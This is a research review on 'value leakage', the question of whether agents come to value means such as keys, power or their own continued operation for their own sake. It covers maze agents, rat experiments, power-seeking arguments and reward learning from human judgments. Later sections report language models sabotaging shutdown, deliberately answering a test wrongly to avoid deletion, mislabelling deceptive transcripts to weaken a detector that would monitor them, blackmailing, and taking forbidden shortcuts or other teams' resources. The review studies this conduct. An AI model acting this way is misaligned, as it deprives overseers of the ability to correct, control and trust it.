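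The cheese result is harder to explain as a failure to perceive the cheese. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* examines a network that tends to go to the top-right corner even when the cheese is elsewhere, and finds internal channels that seem to track the cheese's location. When the researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze, the agent behaved much as before if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and quite differently if it wasn't. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that some channels often point to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. So the network has some information about where the cheese is but still goes to the corner.

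Langosco and colleagues examined the critic in CoinRun by comparing its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the place where the coin used to be.

The experimenters then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's value estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall, so an agent guided by the critic should have stopped there or come back after passing through. Instead, the agents kept moving right in all 114 cases in which they reached the wall. The critic and the policy had learned different wrong goals from the same rewards: the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and the policy had learned to move right.

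A PPO policy can generalise differently from the critic that shapes it during training, which complicates the account of value leakage. Langosco and colleagues note that the policy could go wrong even if the critic had learned the true value function. Their keys and chests experiment is the best evidence of an agent pursuing a useless means, but they report critic tests only for CoinRun, so we don't know how the critic in keys and chests scored a surplus key.

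### How many counterexamples training needs

One reply is that these agents never had a chance to learn the difference. In CoinRun, agents missed the coin far less often when 2% of training levels had it in a random place. Even without such levels, they hit the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence on their behaviour. The problem was harder to fix in the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

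In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the keys-and-chests task and varied the mix of training levels. Most levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, where grabbing every key is close to the best strategy. The rest had 10 keys and 3 chests, like the test levels, and their share ranged from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training on a fixed mix, the agents kept putting keys first until that share reached about 10%. The share needed was about the same in a maze with cheese in the corner, but 1% was enough in a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

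If the critic is wrong in one room out of a hundred, training has an error to correct, but in the keys experiment that wasn't enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why. If total reward in a level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that does perfectly on ordinary levels but ignores the true goal on unusual ones loses, on average, at most the fraction of levels that are unusual. When 1% of levels are unusual, it loses at most 0.01, and real training can easily fall short of the optimum by that much. They got better results with methods that seek out the levels where the agent does badly.

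Agents may stay attracted to an old goal after training on a new one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze for 3 million steps, then trained most of them for another 3 million with a different shape as the goal. They tested 108 agents by putting two objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. After the second stage, agents still favoured features of their first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. The first goal had been an end, though, not a means. The second stage also did little to correct the old preference, because the mazes in this comparison contained only the new goal. Similarly, there was little to correct the stale critic once the agent had switched to the coin.

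### Language models and useless keys

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many examples of goal misgeneralization depend on very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misgeneralization a catastrophe would need. It argues that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. That is a fair point about understanding, but it doesn't show that a model would act on its explanation. Two studies from 2026 bear on that question.

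*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on reaching a goal square in a grid written as text. The prompt explained what the symbols for keys and doors meant. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were wrong, but 75% of those took it towards the key. It reached the goal 98.9% of the time.

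In another grid, the model could choose between two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It also reached the goal less often than in the same grid without the key (71.4% versus 75.5%). With about 100 runs of each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions don't always suppress this association. If so, this is a mild case of pursuing a means that is no longer useful. But the experiment didn't control the model's training, so nobody knows whether the association came from reward or just from text about games.

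In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) came closer to the train-then-break design, using instructions in place of training. They instructed agents managing a simulated stock portfolio to minimise emissions for 16 or 32 steps as an instrumental goal and then, once a threshold had passed, to maximise profit for the last 10. The agents had to notice the threshold themselves. The older GPT-4o-mini did badly. Newer models consistently recognised the change, and most then stayed close to the profit goal, although Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble following it.

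The results were worse when a newer model took over GPT-4o-mini's portfolio and decision record ten steps after the switch should have happened. In the 32-step version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the profit goal within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they already held. This looks to me more like inertia than attachment to low emissions. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and their weights stayed fixed, so no value function was being trained.

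In both studies, models acted against a goal they had been told or had recognised, which weakens the objection. The effects are modest, though, and neither study shows a language model learning to value a means because that means had led to reward.

### Rats that press for food they don't want

Comparisons between value functions and brains often rest on outcome-devaluation experiments. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food less appealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing leads to food it no longer wants. If it was pressing because it wanted the food, it should press less.

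The psychologist Christopher Adams found that whether rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want depends on how much training they have had. In an experiment published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets had been paired with illness, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a long series of later replications.

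The stale critic is one possible explanation. The rat learns that the food is bad while the lever is absent, so its stored score for pressing doesn't change. A rat that relied on this score would keep pressing, whereas a rat that thought ahead to the food would stop at once. On this account, long training shifts the rat from thinking ahead to relying on the score.

Long training produces habits less reliably than textbooks suggest. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people. Rats can also stay sensitive to a reward's current value after long training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats pressed a lever for alcohol, and drinking alcohol beforehand reduced their pressing about as much after at least 100 sessions as it had after 50. Some rats became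 less sensitive over time and others more.

Long training isn't necessary for insensitivity to devaluation either. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports an experiment with 13 rats in which each trial began with the lever sliding into the cage. The rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but insensitive by the sixth. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes learning that starts out insensitive, the reverse of the usual order. The effect is real, but it depends at least as much on the details of the procedure as on the number of repetitions. We therefore can't infer from Adams's rats that training an AI for longer makes it more attached to its means.

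### Approaching the lever

In a related kind of experiment, the rat gets food whatever it does. A lever appears, and soon afterwards food arrives elsewhere in the cage. Some rats, called goal-trackers, go to where the food will be when the lever appears. Others, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and press it, although this has no effect on the food.

Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained rats with a lever and sucrose, then paired the sucrose with illness while the lever was absent. Sign-tracking increased afterwards. In *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like*, devaluation reduced goal-tracking in adult rats but left sign-tracking about the same.

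The difference may lie partly in the rats, not only in any value the lever has acquired. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency*, rats learned, before any training with the lever, that a light predicted food and then that the food made them ill. Those that later became sign-trackers kept visiting the food cup when the light came on, while the others did so less. Both groups had learned the two lessons equally well, so the future sign-trackers apparently didn't combine them. The type isn't entirely fixed, however. Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020) report in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* that goal-trackers also direct more of their behaviour at the lever after extended training.

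The lever in these experiments is only a signal, so sign-tracking is more like going to the corner of the maze than like hoarding keys. Adams's lever was a true means, since pressing it produced the food. But his experiment made the food less valuable and left the lever's connection to it intact, whereas in keys and chests the chests are still worth opening but the extra keys open nothing. A correct value estimate would fall in both cases, but a brain or a network might handle one change well and the other badly.

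### When a habit is not a goal

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport made a similar claim about people, that an adult's motives can become independent of the needs they grew out of. He called this the functional autonomy of motives. One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. The example illustrates the claim without proving it, but it describes something that the rat experiments leave out.

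The banker longs to sail even though he is nowhere near the sea. He would have to take time off, find a boat and perhaps give up some income, and he might do all that for the sake of sailing. A habit requires none of this, because the rat just presses the lever when it appears. If the experimenter took the lever away, a pure habit would give the rat no reason to look for another one. Continued pressing in the standard devaluation test also doesn't show whether the rat's brain still gives pressing a high value or just links the sight of the lever to the movement. Only a stored value would be value leakage in the strict sense.

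*Breaking Habits* (2025) gives a toy example of a habit. An agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other. It can observe its position and whether it has the key. Because it always starts near the key in training, it can learn to head for the door whenever it is far enough along the corridor, without checking for the key. If it then starts an episode next to the door, it tries to go through it without the key. It would be odd to say this agent values the door for its own sake, because it has only learned a shortcut from position to movement.

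Every maze in keys and chests was new, so the agents had to find different routes to the keys and could not just repeat a movement. This supports calling key collection a goal as Koch and colleagues define it, where a system has a goal if describing it that way helps predict its behaviour. But a network could also produce these routes by reacting to the layout at each step, without a plan or a stored value for keys.

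Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is pursuing some goal or if it is following a fixed rule from observations to actions. They tried it on paths they had constructed in a small grid. The test gave a path to the wrong square a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and gave a mostly random path a probability of 0.07. They didn't apply the test to the trained agents in keys and chests, and a high score there wouldn't show that the agent planned.

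Stronger evidence would come from an agent that did something new to get the means. Rats will learn an action whose only result is a cue that used to come with food, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. That alone isn't a fault, since the cue may still predict food. It would be a fault only if a rat that no longer wanted the food kept working for the cue. An experimenter could test the maze agents by putting the surplus keys behind a door that the agents already know how to open, and seeing whether they open it when every chest is empty.

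## Means that help with almost every task: power, resources and knowledge

Keys are useful only where there are chests, but money, computing power, knowledge and staying in operation help with almost any task. Writers on AI safety call these convergent instrumental goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that most of them are forms of power, because each makes an agent better able to achieve whatever goals it has. Overvaluing one of them would be worse than overvaluing keys, because an agent would find chances to get more of it nearly everywhere and could be hard to correct once it had a lot.

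Suppose a company asks an AI agent to analyse some data, and the agent rents a second server because the job won't fit on one. Renting the server is only a step in a plan, so the agent would have no reason to do it if the job fit on one server. An agent that values computing power for its own sake would rent the second server anyway. When a job needs two servers, both agents rent the second one, so nobody could tell them apart.

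The best-known arguments about power-seeking come from Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012), who claimed that an agent with almost any goal will work out that power would help achieve it. That kind of power-seeking is planned, whereas value leakage would draw an agent towards power even when power doesn't help.

### Turner's argument

In 2024 Alex Turner, who had earlier argued that reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it, described how training could produce that pull. Turner starts from the claim that people will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably and on their own, and that this training will strengthen whatever behaviour gets the tasks done. Training also weakens behaviour that reduces reward. If the price of a server is deducted from the agent's reward, an agent that always rents a spare does slightly worse than one that rents only what it needs. This correction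 may be weak, though, as it was with the surplus keys.

Turner's next claim is that many tasks involve seeking power, and that the AI will complete them by seeking it. How many tasks do so is unclear. Much current training uses maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and money or influence is no help in solving an equation. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through training of this sort. At 16 stages they gave it the same 76 prompts, and another model judged whether its answers showed reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The rate was 25.0% before the model's preference training and reinforcement learning. It peaked at 46.1% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning and ended at 11.8%. (The peak is uncertain, because a second judge agreed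 with the first on only 55% of the answers at that stage, against 88% at the end.)

This result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning promotes power-seeking reasoning whatever the tasks are. It doesn't refute Turner, because the training tasks gave the model little reason to seek power. An agent also may not pursue everything it would find useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives the example of a person who has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people. An AI might likewise learn limits on how to get power as well as learning that power is useful.

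From these claims Turner infers that training will repeatedly reinforce steps towards power, and that what it reinforces will probably favour power for the AI's own sake and not just for the user's benefit. The second inference is the least secure part of the argument. Turner acknowledges that an AI seeking power for itself and an AI seeking it temporarily for the user would take the same actions, so reward might strengthen either motive. This is why Turner is interested in training on a model's internal activations as well as its behaviour. The ambiguity makes the selfish motive possible, but Turner concludes that it is likely. Simplicity gives that conclusion some support, since "get more" requires no check on who benefits, just as counting keys requires no check on chests. But for a model that already understands its instructions, "get what the user needs" may be about as simple.

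Turner describes a weak and a strong form of the tendency. In the weak form, an agent reserves a little more computing power than it needs "just in case", and no single decision looks like a bid for power. In the strong form, it acts to secure its own survival at the user's expense and says this will help it serve the user. Neither form requires a long-term plot, and the agent might even believe it is aligned.

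One reader replied that this is ordinary instrumental power-seeking. An agent that can't foresee its tasks is sensible to keep savings or spare capacity, much as people buy insurance. The reader added that every agent has to stop deliberating at some level and act. Turner answered, through another reader, that the reinforced parts of the network would seek power without serving any broader plan. An experiment could in principle separate the two views. The reserve is insurance if it shrinks when spare capacity takes more resources to maintain or the workload becomes predictable, while Turner's description fits better if the reserve stays the same size.

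Turner made two predictions about systems built within three years, but admitted they were vague. Agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own, should be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. They should also seek power in situations unlike their training, but in ways that don't seem to belong to a larger plan. The same reader objected that both predictions already seemed true, and that any flexible, intelligent agent would behave like that. If so, the predictions can't be used to decide between Turner's account and its rival.

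Turner compares power-seeking to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. People train chatbots to produce answers that people approve of, and flattering answers win more approval, so training strengthens flattery. The chatbot ends up echoing the user's beliefs as well as answering the question. However, agreeing with the user can immediately improve the rating of almost any answer, whereas extra power brings reward only on some tasks, and often many steps later. Training therefore has far more opportunities to reinforce flattery than power-seeking.

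### Would training single out power?

Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that training could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring resources. An agent can learn to pursue anything that is consistently correlated with reward. Varied training breaks most accidental correlations. For example, an agent is less likely to learn to head for the corner of a maze if the cheese is often elsewhere. But many real tasks require resources, so the correlation between resources and reward could survive. Ngo and his colleagues compare this goal to the human desire for prestige, which was correlated with reproductive success among our ancestors. If they are right, adding more kinds of task won't help much unless extra resources are useless or harmful in some of them.

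*What goals will AIs have?* (2025) includes a similar idea as the fifth of six hypotheses about an imagined AI of around 2027, trained by reinforcement learning on a huge range of tasks. The AI might acquire proxies, which are goals that correlated with reward in training but not elsewhere. For example, an AI that had played thousands of video games might want to raise any score it could see. Convergent instrumental goals are a special case when the AI pursues them as ends. Because learning and resources are often useful, the AI might develop something like curiosity and a drive to accumulate resources. It might also develop an equivalent of boredom, because highly repetitive situations are often traps.

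The post includes estimates from its three authors, who put the probability that proxies or convergent goals would feature prominently in a true account of the AI's behaviour at 50%, 80% and 50%. Three language models, which didn't see anyone else's answers, gave 40%, 70% and 70%. These are guesses, and they cover proxies of every kind, so we can't infer from them how likely a drive for power is. One commenter found it unnatural to group proxies with convergent goals.

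The post also notes the objection that convergent goals are "somewhat specific, compared to all other proxies". A network could learn to value any of countless features of its training, and only a few of them relate to power. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's argument partly answers this, since most of those features would stop predicting reward once the tasks varied enough. But power is also hard for a network to recognise as a single thing, because it may be money in one task, access to a computer in another and a strong position on a game board in a third. An AI could learn to value money or spare computing power without learning to value power in general.

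Tarsney raises a related doubt about the planned kind of power-seeking. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first lets it choose between outcomes A and B, and the second leads only to C. If we know nothing about the agent's ends, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so it will take the first door with probability 2/3. Tarsney defines convergence in this way, by what an agent with randomly drawn ends would probably do, and shows that several notions of power meet the definition.

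However, Tarsney also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank every set of options. A large budget with few staff might give an agent more or less power than a small budget with many staff, depending on what it wants to do. Knowing that power is convergent then doesn't help us predict the agent's choice. We can predict better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything would serve it well whatever its end. Ambiguity about which option gives more power probably also casts doubt on whether training teaches agents to value power as an end. If the answer differs from task to task, training has no consistent quantity to reinforce.

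### Resisting shutdown or finishing the task

Most of the evidence from language models concerns staying in operation. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently interfered with the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro and some other models interfered less often.

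Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro for each version. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately did what the shutdown required, so a run in which it first tried to save its work counted as a failure.

| Version of the experiment | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
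| Instructions don't mention shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions add that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The reply that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance rests mainly on the rise in compliance from 84% to 100%. The earlier jump from 7% came from adding an instruction to allow shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Palisade's clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and they worked less well than DeepMind's when the DeepMind team tried them.

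The last row is the most relevant to value leakage. After the model had submitted its answers, staying in operation no longer helped with the task, and the resistance disappeared. A model that strongly valued staying in operation for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist. The DeepMind team accepts that the model could still have a mild preference for staying in operation, hidden by a stronger tendency to follow instructions.

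A commenter thought that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. The commenter argued that the models see that avoiding shutdown would help with the task but give explicit instructions more weight, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful means. One of the researchers distinguished between avoiding a shutdown because it would interrupt the current task and having a general tendency towards self-preservation left over from reinforcement learning, and said the first was enough to explain the results. The commenter replied that the risk is much the same if an AI rediscovers the usefulness of survival in every new task. The researcher disagreed, because goals that come from instructions can be limited by instructions. The dispute is important for safety, but both sides were describing a planned step, which isn't value leakage.

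*ShutdownMod* (2026) also reports that agents that don't shut down often say that the task comes first, that it is nearly finished, or that the request may not be genuine. In one case, the model Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was real but postponed it because it hadn't submitted a completed fix. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but suggests that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models it tested are evidence against widespread resistance.

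### What happens when the means is no use

A more direct test is to offer an agent a means that it may use but doesn't need. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) did this with seven simulated workplace tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's resources or interfering with a shutdown control. Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 210 runs per condition.

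When the shortcut was permitted, the agents took it in 17 runs if it was useful and in 1 if it was useless. When the rules forbade a useful shortcut, the agents took it in 4 runs if the official procedure was available and in 37 if that procedure was blocked. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the runs from all conditions and confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official procedure first.

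These agents behaved like planners, unlike the maze agents that collected useless keys. But the experiment would probably miss a weaker pull, because even a useless shortcut takes some effort and a short task gives an agent little chance to accumulate slightly more than it needs.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for that kind of excess. Seven models acted as administrators of a Linux computer, and an AI judge checked whether they acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what their tasks required. The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40. The corrected rates ranged from 0 to about 5.6% per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it sometimes started on later tasks without being asked, which Azarm and colleagues regard as hallucination rather than strategy.

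In some runs the researchers warned the models that a pass rate below 70% would lead to termination. On its own, this warning didn't increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks with the warning and 14 of 700 without it. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by going back to fix earlier failures, and openly gave the threshold as its reason. Some models also refused a genuine order to abandon their work. GPT-5.2 did so in about 40% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 60 to 70%, mostly because they doubted the order was real.

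The low rates roughly fit Turner's second prediction, of power-seeking that isn't part of a larger plan, but ordinary carelessness could also explain them. To check the judge, Azarm and colleagues also told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, and the judge detected power-seeking in all 40 runs. They didn't try steering the model towards other goals, so their results can't test Turner's first prediction.

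In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found more resistance. In their scenarios, a user leaves a decision to an agent, which learns that the decision the user needs would get it shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. Across fifteen models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate was highest, at 69%, when the decision was to give up access or computing power. However, the paper defines self-preservation broadly, to include objecting before complying and handing the decision back to the user, which Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 43% of its cases.

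For 12 of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues changed one circumstance at a time and recorded the main reason the agents gave for resisting:

| Scenario | All self-preservation | Agent cites its own fate | Agent cites the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent faces permanent deletion, and the fallback will probably fail | 30% | 10% | 12% |
| Agent faces restriction instead of deletion | 21% | 3% | 12% |
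| Fallback can do the work without the agent | 22% | 10% | 6% |

The bottom row is the closest match to welding the chest shut, because the agent had a reliable fallback and no longer needed to stay in operation to protect the work. Cases in which the agent cited the task fell by half, but cases in which it cited its own fate didn't fall. This is what we would expect if some models valued their own continuation apart from the task. It isn't proof, because the reasons the agents gave may not be the real ones. An agent might also value its survival as a means to being useful in later tasks.

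Zhang and colleagues also kept the decision the same and varied who stood to lose from it. Agents taking a short knowledge test deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion and replacement, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. Agents labelling transcripts to train a deception detector passed off deceptive ones as honest in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a person.

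The knowledge test is probably the best evidence here that agents value staying in operation for its own sake. Wrong answers didn't help with the test, so the immediate task can't explain them. But other comparisons suggest that much of what looks like self-preservation protects something else. Agents told to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory held a clinic's only copy of its notes. When a service was due to be removed to cut costs, they improperly protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves (64% against 51%).

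### Role-play and imitation

A model might also resist shutdown because it is role-playing. Its training text includes many stories about machines that fight to stay switched on, and a dramatic threat of deletion may prompt it to continue such a story. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and concludes that neither rules out role-play or instruction-following. One of them tested 16 models in scenarios where a harmful action was the only way to preserve their goal, so it may have measured problem-solving rather than self-preservation.

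Zhang and colleagues report that, in the study of 16 models, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was an evaluation. We would expect the reverse if it were only playing along with an obvious test. The newer evidence is less clear. In their recorded reasoning, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B identified nearly every episode of SurvAIval as a probable test, but they still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of them, respectively.

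That reasoning also differed between models. Kimi K3's was mostly about the users who depended on it. Qwen3.8-27B's kept returning to its assigned goal, which Zhang and colleagues think looks more like playing a role than self-protection. The model whose reasoning best fits a concern for its own survival is gpt-oss-120b. It mentioned its survival in 45 to 67% of episodes in most conditions, but in only 4% when it faced restriction instead of deletion.

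*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the same performance figures in two roles, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. If the model rejects the upgrade in the first role and recommends it in the second, general caution about upgrades can't explain the difference. Role-play could, because a model that argued for its assigned role would give the same two answers.

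Models may have learned some of this behaviour from people. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that this might reflect a general reluctance to harm other agents, possibly copied from human data. Reward for staying in operation wouldn't obviously teach a model to protect a different one.

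Developers can also instil the tendency without any reward. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on example answers in which the model treats its continued operation as worth preserving, because shutdown would mean losing accumulated context and leaving work unfinished. Each example was a single reply, but the researchers tested the models in 36 scenarios with conversations of up to eight turns. Self-preservation was strongest in the models whose examples gave them a personal stake in continuing.

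Even a model that clearly valued its own survival might have learned this from stories or example answers rather than from tasks in which survival led to reward. None of the studies of shutdown and self-preservation traces the behaviour to such tasks. Alparslan and colleagues followed a model through reinforcement learning, but the rate they measured was lower at the end than at the start.

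## How human judgments put means into a learned reward function

Developers often can't write down a reward function for what they want, so they have a program learn one from people's choices. A reward function learned this way can assign reward to a means before any agent has trained on it. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she likes from what she picks. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, which could mean that she enjoys them more or that she dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she enjoys them more, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them for her health, it would help her more to find a healthier ice cream.

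### Learning rewards from comparisons

Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, describes the usual method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017. A person sees two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a short sequence of states and actions, and picks the better one. A model gives each state a reward, adds up the rewards in each clip and turns the difference into a probability:

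P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sum for A − sum for B))

If the sums are equal, the probability is 50%. The probability rises to 73% if A's sum is higher by 1, and to 95% if A's sum is higher by 3. Training adjusts the rewards until the choices people made are as probable as possible. An agent then learns to collect as much of this fitted reward as it can.

The formula assumes that people consider only the rewards inside the clips. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which this is implausible. A robot should reach a treasure quickly, so each step gives a reward of −1. One clip shows a single step away from the treasure, and the other shows two steps towards it. The rewards sum to −1 and −2, so the formula predicts that people will pick the first clip 73% of the time. Most people would surely pick the second, because it leaves the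 robot closer to the treasure.

Marklund and Van Roy propose that people instead go by the bootstrapped return:

score = sum of rewards before the last state + V(last state)

V is the person's own estimate of the last state's value, so it depends on their beliefs, which may be wrong. Someone who thought a robot leaving the grid on the left would reappear on the right, near the treasure, would sensibly pick the first clip. Similarly, a chess player who cares only about winning will often prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen.

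### When the fitted reward is the value function

Suppose a judge watches one-step clips of the room with the key and the chest, and chooses between them according to the standard formula. Marklund and colleagues attach rewards to states, so let the open chest have a reward of 10 and the other two states none. With a discount of 0.9, a well-informed judge values the open chest at 10, holding the key at 9 and the start at 8.1. From the start, picking up the key leads to a state worth 9 and waiting leads to one worth 8.1, so the judge prefers picking up the key 71% of the time. Once the agent has the key, opening the chest leads to a state worth 10 and waiting leads to one worth 9, so the judge prefers opening the chest 73% of the time.

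The standard formula matches these percentages only if holding the key gets 0.9 more reward than the start, and the open chest gets 1 more than holding the key. If we set the open chest at its true reward of 10, the fitted rewards are 9 for holding the key and 8.1 for the start, although the true reward for both is 0.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 2, which covers comparisons between single steps that begin in the same state. If the data is unlimited and the comparisons connect every pair of states, directly or through a chain, the fitted reward equals the judge's value function plus a constant.

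The proof relies on both clips beginning in the same state, so that state's reward cancels. The judge's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states, while the formula's prediction depends only on the difference in their fitted rewards. The best fit reproduces the judge's probabilities exactly, and each probability corresponds to a single difference, so the two differences must be equal. Chains of comparisons extend this equality to every pair of states.

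The theorem holds even if the judge's values are incorrect. A judge who wrongly believed that polishing the key helps open the chest would also put a reward for polishing into the fitted function.

In longer clips, a state in the middle affects the judge's score through its reward, while a state at the end affects it through its value. The standard formula gives each state one number for both roles, so the fitted number tends to fall between the state's reward and its value, at a point that depends on which clips people see. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two actions available in the same state, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 0.5. If the first action appears in a clip that ends in a state worth 1, and the second in a clip that ends in a state worth −1, the clips total 1 and −0.5, and people pick the clip with the worse action 82% of the time. If enough of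 the data consists of pairs like this, the worse action gets the higher fitted reward, even though every judgment about value was correct.

Longer clips alone are unlikely to solve the problem when rewards are rare. In the room, any clip that ends before the chest opens contains no reward, so a preference between two such clips can only reflect value.

Van Roy describes a case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People compared clips of the game, and an agent trained on a reward function fitted to their comparisons climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy attributes this to mixing reward with value. The judges presumably wanted the player to get the key and so preferred clips that ended higher up the ladder.

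### How people reward a dog's steps

Psychologists have tested how people give feedback when they are trying to teach. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported two experiments with virtual dogs. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) added several more.

In the first experiment, 39 people helped train dogs to cross a nine-tile grid to a house by following a path and keeping out of a garden. Each person watched 24 different dogs take one step each, and responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1).

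The researchers added up the feedback for a six-step loop in which a dog walks up the path, turns right, cuts back down through the garden and returns to where it began. The total averaged +1.20. A dog that only maximized reward would therefore do better to keep going round than to enter the house. Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that made at least one loop worthwhile.

The feedback followed two main patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, so they were judging the quality of each action. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction. The second pattern makes loops even easier to exploit, because a dog can earn rewards by walking back and forth along the path.

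People might stop rewarding intermediate steps once a dog has learned the task. In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight days. Its performance improved until it was perfect on days six and seven, and on day eight it walked the loop. The average total for the loop fell to +0.67, but 24 of the 37 people still gave it a positive total. In a later version with seven days of perfect performance, the average fell to +0.19, which could be due to chance, though people still rewarded the correct steps along the path.

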